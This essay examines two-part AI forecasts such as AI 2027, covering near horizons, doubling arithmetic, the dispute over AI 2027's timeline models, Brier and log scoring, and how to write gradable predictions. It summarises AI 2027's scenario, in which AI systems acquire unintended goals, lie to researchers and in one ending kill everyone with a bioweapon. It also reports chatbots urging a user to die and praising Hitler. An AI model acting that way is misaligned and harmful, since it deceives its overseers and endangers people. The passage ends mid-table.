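# Forecasts that join checkable near-term predictions to a long-range scenario

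## The two parts of the forecast and where the form comes from

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecasts how artificial intelligence might develop from then until about 2030. It is the best-known example of a forecast in two parts. The near part makes specific claims that anyone can check within a year or two, such as how much money AI companies will earn and what their systems will be able to do. The far part continues as a story, told in the same detail but with much less confidence. The near horizon is the date where the near part ends and the far part begins. Such a forecast is difficult to write or judge mostly because the two parts rest on different evidence but are presented as one continuous text, by the same people and in the same tone.

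The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2025 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) are impressive but unreliable. During 2026 OpenBrain uses its own agents for AI research and improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them, while China pools its researchers and chips in one national project. Early in 2027 China steals OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and OpenBrain automates coding. AI systems then take over AI research, and by the end of the year there is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. By then the systems have acquired goals their makers never intended. Researchers catch one of them lying, the news leaks, and the story splits into two endings. In one, according to the AI Futures Project's plot summary, OpenBrain keeps racing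 until an AI that the US government has come to depend on kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, outside researchers help build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee, and the committee uses its power in a mostly benign way.

### Two boundaries in one forecast

Between its entries for late 2026 and January 2027, "AI 2027" has a note headed "Why our uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026". The authors call the forecast up to that point "substantially more grounded than what follows", both because later years are further away and because the effects of AI begin to compound in 2027. For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on extending straight trend lines for the computing power that goes into AI, the efficiency of algorithms and scores on benchmark tests. From 2027 in the scenario, AI noticeably speeds up the research that produces the next AI,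 so they project faster progress than those lines would give. They admit that this feedback is much harder to predict.

Feedback can add more error to a forecast than distance in time does, because each milestone depends on the speed-up from the one before. AI 2027 describes this speed-up with a multiplier. At 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. In the story the multiplier is 4 when AI becomes a superhuman coder, 25 when it becomes a superhuman researcher and 2,000 at superintelligence. Suppose the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher needs four years of ordinary work on algorithms. At a multiplier of 4 the step takes one year. If the true multiplier is 2, it takes two years, and every later milestone slips by at least that extra year. AI 2027 gives a correspondingly wide margin for its own timeline.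 In the story AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything over the course of 2027, but AI 2027 considers it plausible that this could happen up to about five times faster or slower, a range from ten weeks to five years.

The near part, by contrast, gives figures that anyone can compare with the world. For 2026 it has 38 gigawatts of peak power going to AI worldwide, a 30% rise in the stock market, a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, and $35 billion in revenue for OpenBrain, which stands in for whichever real company leads. But not everything before 2027 is a trend. In the story, China's leader decides in mid-2026 to nationalise AI research, a decision that could not have been predicted from a trend.

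The AI Futures Project draws a second boundary in its tabletop exercise, a four-hour game for eight to fourteen players that simulates the development of advanced AI. The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project chose this date because, according to its *About Us* page, it is the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The project thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before someone automates the research engineer, and that no company is likely to be secure enough to keep China out anytime soon. After April 2027 governments start to consider extreme moves, and the games' outcomes vary widely. In some games officials pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power, while a few games escalate to a world war.

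So one forecast can have two boundaries for different reasons. Extrapolation is no longer enough after the end of 2026, and from April 2027 the course of events depends on what a few governments choose to do.

### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and the terms for grading them

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, while a projection is a claim about what follows if stated assumptions hold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their task horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that an AI completes at a given success rate. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) reports that the task horizon for software work at a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A typical projection is that if the task horizon now doubles every four months, it will reach 96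 hours in February 2027. A reader can accept the arithmetic and still think the doubling will stop. The projection becomes a forecast only if the person making it also claims that the doubling will continue.

A scenario is a described course of events. Its author may present it as likely, but planners mostly don't. Officials at the British Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a runaway acceleration, so that ministries could test their policies against each. They state that the scenarios are "not predictions" and decline to estimate how likely any of them is, so it would make little sense to grade the set by which scenario came true. A recommended future, such as the AI Futures Project's later scenario *AI 2040*, differs from these because its author wants it to happen.

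*AI 2027* looks like a planning scenario, but its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". Its long-range part is therefore a forecast written as a scenario, and the usual forecasting terms apply to it. The figures in the following examples are invented.

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% probability expects such events to happen seven times out of ten. A conditional probability is the probability of an event given that another event has happened. If the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is 40%, and the chance that superintelligence follows within a year of the coder's arrival is 50%, then the chance that both happen on that schedule is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Almost every claim in the long-range part of such a forecast is conditional in this way, even where the text doesn't state the condition.

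AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as human experts at virtually all cognitive work, though forecasters' definitions vary. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding humans. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 30% later or never. Her modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027. Her median year, the first by which AGI is at least 50% likely to have arrived, is 2028, because the chances for 2026 through 2028 add up to 55%. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the mode usually comes before the median.

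In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the *AI 2027* site saying that the year in the title had been the team's modal year for AGI at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's text to make it livelier, had said much the same at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median for the start of the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that runs faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team had in mind. The April 2027 boundary can therefore hardly be robust as a date, though the order of events is more likely to be.

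Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predictions come true. Of twenty predictions made at 80%, about sixteen should come true; if only ten do, the forecaster was overconfident. Measuring calibration requires many predictions, which the near-term part of a forecast can include. The long-range part is a single chain of events, so an early miss invalidates much of what follows.

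### Where the form comes from

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a defence think tank in California, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Art Kleiner writes in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future* that Leo Rosten, one of the film people Kahn spent time with, suggested calling them "scenarios". Kahn believed that people could plan better for the future but not predict it, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. The Hudson Institute, the think tank he later co-founded, made this a rule. Its *The Use of Scenarios* states that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device" but is useful because it widens the range of possibilities people consider and makes the analyst deal with details and dynamics that are easy to skip in abstract discussion. Even a few arbitrarily chosen cases can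 help if the analyst works through them closely.

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell tried something like a two-part forecast before it turned to scenarios. Its 1965 planning system looked six years ahead, covering the first year in detail and the next five more broadly. Pierre Wack, who led planning work at Shell in the 1970s, recalled in *Scenarios* (1985) that managers had unconsciously designed this system for a world of "more of the same". Internal studies then suggested that the oil market would soon turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market, a break that the six-year plan could not show. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Ted Newland and Henk Alkema had presented the first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971, and Wack joined them at about that time.

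Wack's main contribution was to separate what he called predetermined elements from uncertainties. When heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, an observer can foresee high water at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares about a week after the rain, because the cause has already happened. A data centre already under construction is a similar element in an AI forecast. Wack thought that such elements always exist but that there are seldom enough of them to support a single forecast, so he built several scenarios around the remaining uncertainties.

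During 1972 and early 1973 his team warned that oil might go from $2 a barrel to as much as $10. By 1975 it had reached $13. The episode made the method famous, and Kleiner credits it with helping Shell to prosper more than its rivals. He also reports in strategy+business that Shell often ignored its own scenarios afterwards, at great cost. The historian Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that the company also used its scenarios strategically, to answer claims by the oil exporters' cartel OPEC and by the Club of Rome that oil was a limited resource. Scenarios about AI can also serve the interests of the people who write them.

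The practice of offering one dated story as a best guess came out of AI Impacts' *Vignettes Workshop* (2021), a small online event that Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo organised that June. Neither Kahn nor Wack had done this. Grace and Kokotajlo asked participants to write plausible future histories of AI, criticise the implausible parts of each other's and amend them. Kokotajlo later told Jasmine Sun, in the interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that many participants wrote fiction about a day in the life of a character in 2035, while he and a few others wrote timelines that began in the present and put dates on events.

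Kokotajlo (2021) expanded a scenario of his own into an essay, *What 2026 looks like*, which set out the method: write a history of 2022, assume that it happened, write 2023 on that basis, and repeat. He objected that most stories start from an ending and work backwards, while real events unfold forwards. He intended to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia", but he published only the years to 2026, to get comments before writing the rest. OpenAI then hired him, which limited what he could say in public, so the sequel, *AI 2027*, had to wait until he had left the company and founded the AI Futures Project. In 2021 he thought the world would diverge quickly from his essay, but it stayed closer to it than he expected.

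### The case for joining the two parts, and the worry

Kokotajlo regards narrative as a complement to ordinary forecasting with probabilities and deadlines. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that people who debate the future in abstractions such as "fast takeoff" often talk past each other, and that a story shows what each of them has in mind. Writing a story also raises questions that nobody had asked. In one of the team's war games, a player proposed that the superhuman AIs design a working lie detector, which the team had not been thinking about. Kokotajlo told Sun that in the game the device made a treaty between the United States and China possible, since each side could test the other's leaders daily. The president also used it to check loyalty at home, he said, which set off a coup.

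The other argument for writing a forecast as a dated story is accountability, because readers can check years later who was right, which they can't do with vague claims. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who would later hold its errors against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. The *AI 2027* team offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. They received only about fifteen scenarios, most of them poor by Kokotajlo's account. Accountability also works much better for the near-term predictions. Readers can check the predictions for 2026 while there is still time to act on the result, but they may not be able to check the long-range ones until it is too late to act, and in one of the scenario's two endings nobody survives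 to check them.

The near-term predictions may give the long-range scenario a credibility it has not earned. Wack had seen this problem with business forecasts. They are right more often than not, he wrote, and "that is what makes them so dangerous", because they work while the world stays the same and fail when it shifts. He cited a study by Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who found that the best-known American economic forecasters had done well for more than half of the period since 1970 but had made large errors on four occasions, mostly around recessions and recoveries. Their accuracy in calm years was therefore a poor guide to how they would do when conditions changed. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts for the following year was growth of 2.1%, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

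*AI 2027* is a clear example of credit moving in this way. In the preface, Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that "much of this is guesswork" and two sentences later cite their "excellent track record". Alexander opened his introduction with the success of the 2021 essay. In 2026 he cited the team's earlier accuracy again, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, this time to present a work that he calls a wish list. None of this is dishonest, and it is fair to mention a forecasting record, but such a record is little evidence that a wish list is wise.

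Kokotajlo accepts much of the objection. He agreed with Sun that the format can create an illusion of certainty, and he called the probability of this exact story "extremely small". He proposes writing more stories, so that readers see a branching tree. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* similarly recommends building a variety of futures to counter overconfidence and tunnel vision. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they share everything up to the fork late in 2027, so the second ending offers no alternative to a reader who doubts the shared part.

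Collier found the 2021 essay frighteningly accurate but some things in *AI 2027*, especially in its second half, intuitively implausible. She asked him how much the essay's accuracy should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he said. He pointed out that *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead than the essay did but has to get through more technological transitions, including new architectures and the intelligence explosion itself. That seems about right. An accurate near-term forecast is real evidence that the forecasters understand the field. It is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does the research, because *AI 2027* itself says that the straight-line trends behind its forecast for 2025 and 2026 are no longer a sufficient guide at that point.

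## Deciding where the checkable part ends

*AI 2027* ends its checkable part at the same date, the end of 2026, for every variable in its story. A single date is easy to remember, but the variables in a forecast become unpredictable at different times. A data centre that will open in eighteen months already has a site and a budget, while a head of state can change policy tomorrow. Forecasters do better to decide how far ahead they can predict each variable before choosing where the text should turn from predictions into story.

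### A near horizon for each variable

The forecaster first lists every quantity and event that the scenario depends on, then asks what each prediction is based on, because that determines how long the prediction remains reliable.

If the forecast rests on a measured trend, the forecaster can extend the slowest and fastest growth rates that an informed person would defend, and end the checkable part where the results differ by more than her readers can tolerate, say by a factor of three. She should also look at whether the inputs behind the trend can keep growing. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that investment and research staff cannot keep growing at their present rates for more than a few years. If AI hasn't automated a good deal of work by then, he expects the growth in computing power for training to slow.

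Predictions about projects that are already funded stay reliable until roughly the date the last of them opens. Most human decisions can't be predicted reliably even in the near term. Elections and the start dates of laws are exceptions because they are scheduled, but a surprise decision by one leader belongs in the long-range scenario even if the forecast dates it to next month. Where a variable is subject to a feedback loop, the forecaster can calculate it with and without the feedback and end the checkable part where the two results differ by more than the error she will accept.

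Finally, she checks that someone will still be measuring the variable on her chosen date. If not, she moves the near horizon earlier. The table applies these questions to five variables from *AI 2027* and its supplements.

| Variable | What the prediction rests on | What ends its near part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power going to AI (38 gigawatts in 2026) | Funded data centres, then a trend | The last funded project opens |
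| Revenue of the leading company ($35 billion in 2026) | A measured trend | Fast and slow growth rates diverge |
| Task horizon | A measured trend | The rates diverge, or the test stops working |
| China nationalises AI research (mid-2026) | One leader's decision | It has no near part |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI (1.5 in 2026) | A feedback loop | Results with and without feedback diverge |

If a forecast uses a single date to separate its checkable predictions from its scenario, that date should be the earliest near horizon among the variables that drive the others. In *AI 2027*, the speed-up of research drives almost every later event. Slower variables can still have checkable predictions after that date, so a forecast could include a firm figure for power use in 2028 alongside a scenario that nobody expects to grade.

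It is best to do all this before writing the story. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished its forecast of computing power early and could easily adjust those figures later. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve after that, came late in the project. Moving those events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little.

### How accuracy falls with distance

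The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project, which collected specialists' forecasts on political and economic questions, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Accuracy fell the further ahead the specialists forecast, and Tetlock later wrote that it had "declined toward chance five years out". Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields and, on changes of leader, policy and the economy, to beat a simple extrapolation of how often such changes happen.

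People sometimes cite that remark as a general limit on forecasting. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at the scores again and found that they dropped less than he had assumed. Tetlock's 2005 book also compares forecasts one or two years ahead with forecasts mostly three to five years ahead, so it barely tests forecasts of ten years or more.

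The Good Judgment Project, a later Tetlock tournament, is more useful for a near-term part that covers about a year. Most of its questions looked one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser reports, from an unpublished project document, roughly how often forecasters were on the right side of 50% at different times before a question closed. At about 375 days, ordinary participants did about as well as chance. The best performers, called superforecasters, did much better than chance and roughly as well as they did at 125 days. So whether a year is too far ahead can depend on who is forecasting.

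Muehlhauser mainly wanted to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and he largely failed. He found a few systematic studies, all with serious flaws, and paid for a new one that also proved hard to learn from. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. In one from 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration, and without a simple method to compare them against, nobody can tell whether their questions were hard or easy. He also doubted that results from one kind of question would apply to another.

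*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides some better evidence. It scores forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Participants estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes.

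The study uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The "base rate" rows show the score for assigning every candidate a probability equal to the average frequency of change, which Tetlock and colleagues calculated with hindsight.

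| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Errors grow partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five, so comparing them with the base-rate error is more informative than looking at the raw score. On borders, the forecasters' error was about two-thirds of the base-rate error at 5 and 10 years but nearly nine-tenths of it at 25, so most of their advantage had gone. On nuclear status, the specialists' error was still half the base-rate error after 25 years. Specialist knowledge helped with nuclear weapons but made no difference with borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest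 that the engineering needed for a bomb follows much better-defined principles than the politics of secession.

The samples included only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly to give people a chance, and concede that this amounted to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". One sudden event could also have reversed a ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the risk of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, against 13% for the others. The specialists scored better because no nuclear weapons were used. If any had been used by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

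These results support choosing a separate near-term cutoff for each variable, since the same people using the same scale kept their advantage for 25 years on one topic and lost most of it on another. The number of years can't be carried over to an AI forecast, because AI changes much faster. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons in a generation, whereas the length of the tasks that leading AI systems can complete has recently doubled several times in a single year.

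### Steady doubling and accelerating growth

The checkable part of a forecast can be short even when the trend is very regular, if the trend is steep. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time for the task horizon of about 196 days over the full series since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for cyber tasks, measured at an 80% success rate. An informed person could defend a doubling time of either four or seven months.

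A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. After one year, a four-month doubling time gives a factor of 8 and a seven-month one gives 3.3, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 2.4. After three years, they give 512 and 35, which differ by a factor of about 14.5. The difference passes a factor of three after roughly fifteen months, so a forecaster who chose that tolerance would set the near horizon there.

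Now suppose that each doubling takes less time than the one before, because AI speeds up AI research or because longer tasks stop being much harder. Let the first doubling take *d* months and each later one a fraction *r* of the previous one. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

*d* + *dr* + *dr*² + … + *dr*^(*n*−1) = *d*(1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*).

As *n* grows, *r*^*n* shrinks towards zero, and the total time approaches *d*/(1 − *r*) without exceeding it. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, *r* is 0.9 and the limit is 4/0.1, or 40 months, so the curve has infinitely many doublings within 40 months. The limit is 80 months if each doubling takes 5% less time, and 400 months, or more than 33 years, if each takes 1% less. The table shows how many times longer the task horizon becomes under each assumption.

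| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Reaches infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 7 months | 3.3 | 11 | 35 | Never |
| Doubles every 4 months | 8 | 64 | 512 | Never |
| 4 months at first, then 5% less each time | 9 | 124 | about 3,200 | 80 months |
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 10.5 | 415 | about 3.8 million | 40 months |

By the third year, the assumption about acceleration affects the result more than anything else. Even the starting point stops mattering, because the 10% curve reaches infinity at 40 months whether AI can handle one-minute or one-day tasks today.

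Early data can hardly show whether time horizons will keep doubling every four months or start at that pace and then take 5% less time for each further doubling. After a year, they would have grown by a factor of 8 on the steady curve and about 9 on the accelerating one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is more than the gap between the two curves. A forecaster could therefore predict the first year well and still not know which curve she was on, even though the accelerating curve reaches infinity in under seven years and the steady one never does.

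### The dispute over AI 2027's timeline models

The AI timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* relied on a curve of this kind. It gave a 45% chance that the task horizon would grow at an accelerating rate, 45% that it would double steadily and 10% that its growth would slow. In the accelerating case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. Lifland told AXRP that the team had set this reduction crudely, because it seemed "roughly reasonable", and had not allowed for uncertainty in it.

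In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised both of the forecast's methods in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One method extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time until AI becomes a superhuman coder. The other estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering tasks, and then adds time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. titotal objected that the models had very little empirical validation, that no data supported the acceleration, and that the choice of accelerating curve was arbitrary. The forecasters had also used their own judgement for the RE-Bench date instead of their fitted curve.

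The arithmetic above explains why the acceleration mattered so much. One reader switched it off in the team's later model, so that the task horizon grew exponentially with the effective computing power used in training. With that change, AI able to replace human coders did not arrive in the model until 2042.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They apologised for a graph they had posted on Twitter, admitting that it did not closely match their model's typical output when a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and agreed that their RE-Bench dates fitted badly with their own task-horizon forecast. They also agreed that they should have explained more clearly that their "exponential" case accelerated too, once the model added the effect of AI on AI research, and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by hand.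 Lifland accepted that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

The team kept its main conclusion and, in a longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, maintained that the errors did not add up to a bad model. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that a forecast has to include important effects even when nobody has data on them, and that theirs was the least bad model available. An updated version, with median dates of 2029 and 2030, still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at about 25% to 40%. They said that someone very confident that the growth had no built-in acceleration should lower that figure a good deal, though it would stay above 10%.

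Lifland argues that growth in AI's task horizon will accelerate because AI will eventually beat the best humans at essentially every task, however long. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. He also thinks that an AI needs many new skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but few to go from hundred-year projects to five-hundred-year ones. Both arguments are reasons to expect the doubling to speed up at some point, but neither establishes when. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, suggested that someone with other intuitions could fit the past data equally well and have the curve reach infinity in 2045. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend and broadly agree on how to extend it.

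The team later found a larger mistake of its own. In the model, if AI made research twice as productive, progress went twice as fast, even though each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Correcting this is one reason the probability of 2027 is lower in the newer model. In that model, Lifland puts the probability of acceleration at about 90%, up from 45%, but with a wide range for its strength.

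titotal had the better argument about what the data could support. The team is right that leaving out acceleration is also an assumption, because a forecaster who extends the straight line expects the trend not to change. But a forecaster can choose a near horizon without settling that dispute. If the date of the superhuman coder depends on a parameter that no data determine, that date belongs in the long-range part, where *AI 2027* put it.

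### When the measure fails first

Sometimes a variable is still predictable but nobody can measure it. Muehlhauser's example is a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources with figures for some years but none for 2000, so they had to guess.

METR's task horizon had this problem within about a year of becoming the standard measure. Once a system completes most of METR's longest tasks, the test can no longer measure how much more it can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. From its February 2026 level of 12 hours, the task horizon would pass 16 hours in less than two months if it doubled every four months, and in less than three months if it doubled every seven. The near horizon for this variable was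 therefore less than three months away, although the gap between the two rates alone would have allowed fifteen months.

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its task horizon was at least 16 hours. It published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but does not regard them as robust, and its tracker showed nothing newer in early September. The present tasks therefore can't be used to grade the projection of 96 hours for February 2027, which follows from four-month doubling, even if AI reaches that horizon on time. Lifland told AXRP the task suite was "basically saturated" and did not know whether METR would extend it.

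The *AI 2027* team has since added two other measures to its model. One is coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Uplift is directly relevant to when AI will automate coding, but estimates of its current level differ widely. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which it considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, who may well exaggerate, gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said that METR could no longer really measure uplift because nobody wanted to give up using AI. The other measure is the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue is much easier to check, but it also rises when a company devotes more of its chips to serving customers, so it is less closely tied to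 what AI can do.

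## Writing near-term predictions that can be graded

A forecaster has to word each near-term prediction so that a stranger could grade it. This requires a resolution criterion, a grading rule fixed in advance that specifies the quantity or event, the date, the source that will settle the question, and what to do in doubtful cases. The prediction also needs a probability so that readers can tell a confident claim from a hunch.

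People often notice what a prediction left unspecified only when they try to grade it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marked this "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is the wrong thing to count. Amodei had not said what to count or whose code he meant. The State of AI Report (2026) marks as correct a prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake its American rivals on "a major leaderboard", because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on one ranking for web development. A stricter grader could have required first place on an overall ranking.

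Dates cause the same trouble. *AI 2027* forecast two benchmark scores for "mid-2025". Readers of the LessWrong post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) took this to mean August, then disagreed about whether a score from 29 September was one month or a month and a half late.

A criterion can also be exact but have no source that could settle it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. Her test was whether the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff. No company will run that experiment, so the grade would depend on somebody's opinion.

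### Rewriting three sentences of AI 2027

*AI 2027* predicts that AI models in late 2025 "are frequently updated to newer versions". The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) treats this as correct, because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of one base model and companies now release models more often. A reader gave the prediction a B- to B because he took "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week. One of the authors replied that the scenario puts such continual learning in early 2027. A gradable version might read as follows (the thresholds and probabilities in these rewrites are invented).

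> From 1 July to 31 December 2025, at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will release three or more versions of its leading general-purpose model. A version counts only if the company states that it made that version by training an earlier model further. The probability of this prediction coming true is 80%.

The author has had to decide how many updates count as "frequently". She has also made the prediction about public releases, because the original sentence describes a model that OpenBrain is still developing internally, which outsiders can't observe. Her last rule may be too strict, because outsiders are guessing that the three GPT models are linked, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. She must either loosen the rule or lower her probability. If one of the companies released three such versions in the first half of 2025, she is predicting only that that company won't slow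 down.

The same entry says that there are "no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024", such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote excludes behaviour that the user prompted. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. The AI Futures Project lists this as a potential counterexample but can't say whether it counts, because users had prompted only some of the behaviour.

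> From 3 April to 31 December 2025, no chatbot with at least ten million monthly users will threaten a user, urge a user to die or praise mass murder, unless the user asked it to. An incident counts only if two national newspapers report it and quote the exchange. Partial prompting by the user does not disqualify an incident. The probability that no such incident occurs is 60%.

Grok's posts probably make the prediction false under this rule, but would not under the opposite rule. The original authors could have chosen either rule in April 2025, when neither choice favoured them.

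For late 2026, *AI 2027* has the job market for junior software engineers "in turmoil".

> In the last quarter of 2026, the number of employed American software developers aged 22 to 27, as measured by the Current Population Survey, will be at least 10% lower than a year earlier. Probability: 35%.

"Turmoil" could also have meant falling pay, or people changing jobs more often. The rewritten prediction leaves out the cause, since high interest rates can also reduce hiring. To include AI as the cause, the author would have to compare young developers with young workers in jobs that AI affects less. She should also check that 10% is more than the survey's sampling error for such a small group.

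All three versions are narrower than the originals and much duller. An author can keep the story readable by putting the predictions in notes, as *AI 2027* did with its benchmark forecasts.

Readers can also make someone else's forecast gradable. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* adds a failure condition: the prediction is wrong if by the start of July 2027 AI obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. Redwood Research interpreted "we expect" as a probability of about 50%, although some of Anthropic's other statements sounded more like 25%. Anthropic had offered few earlier checkpoints, so Redwood Research made its own by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. One checkpoint is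 that by June 2026 research engineers work almost three times as fast with AI as without it. Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

### Scoring, and what to compare a score with

For a set of *N* predictions, the Brier score is the average of the squared differences between each probability *p* and its outcome *o* (1 or 0):

*B* = [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*_N − *o*_N)²] / *N*

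The logarithmic score uses *q*, the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she said 70% and the event did not happen, *q* is 0.3.

*L* = [ln *q*₁ + … + ln *q*_N] / *N*

Unlike Brier scores, logarithmic scores are better the higher they are, up to a maximum of zero.

A forecaster gets the best expected score under both rules by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has probability *b* but announces *p*. Her expected Brier score is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *b*), which is zero only at *p* = *b*, so announcing a higher or lower probability than she believes makes the expected score worse. The rules differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. Someone who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. Her logarithmic score is −4.6,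 but at 100% it would have been minus infinity, and no number of later successes could offset it.

The next table lists an invented forecaster's five predictions for the coming year. The last two columns show a simple rule that extends each trend and allows for how far past years differed from it.

| Prediction | Her probability | Happened? | Brier | Log | Rule's probability | Rule's Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
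| Leading AI company's revenue doubles | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.11 | 95% | 0.003 |
| AI data centres pass a set level of power use | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | −0.22 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Task horizon passes a set length | 70% | No | 0.49 | −1.20 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Price of AI output halves | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | −0.51 | 40% | 0.36 |
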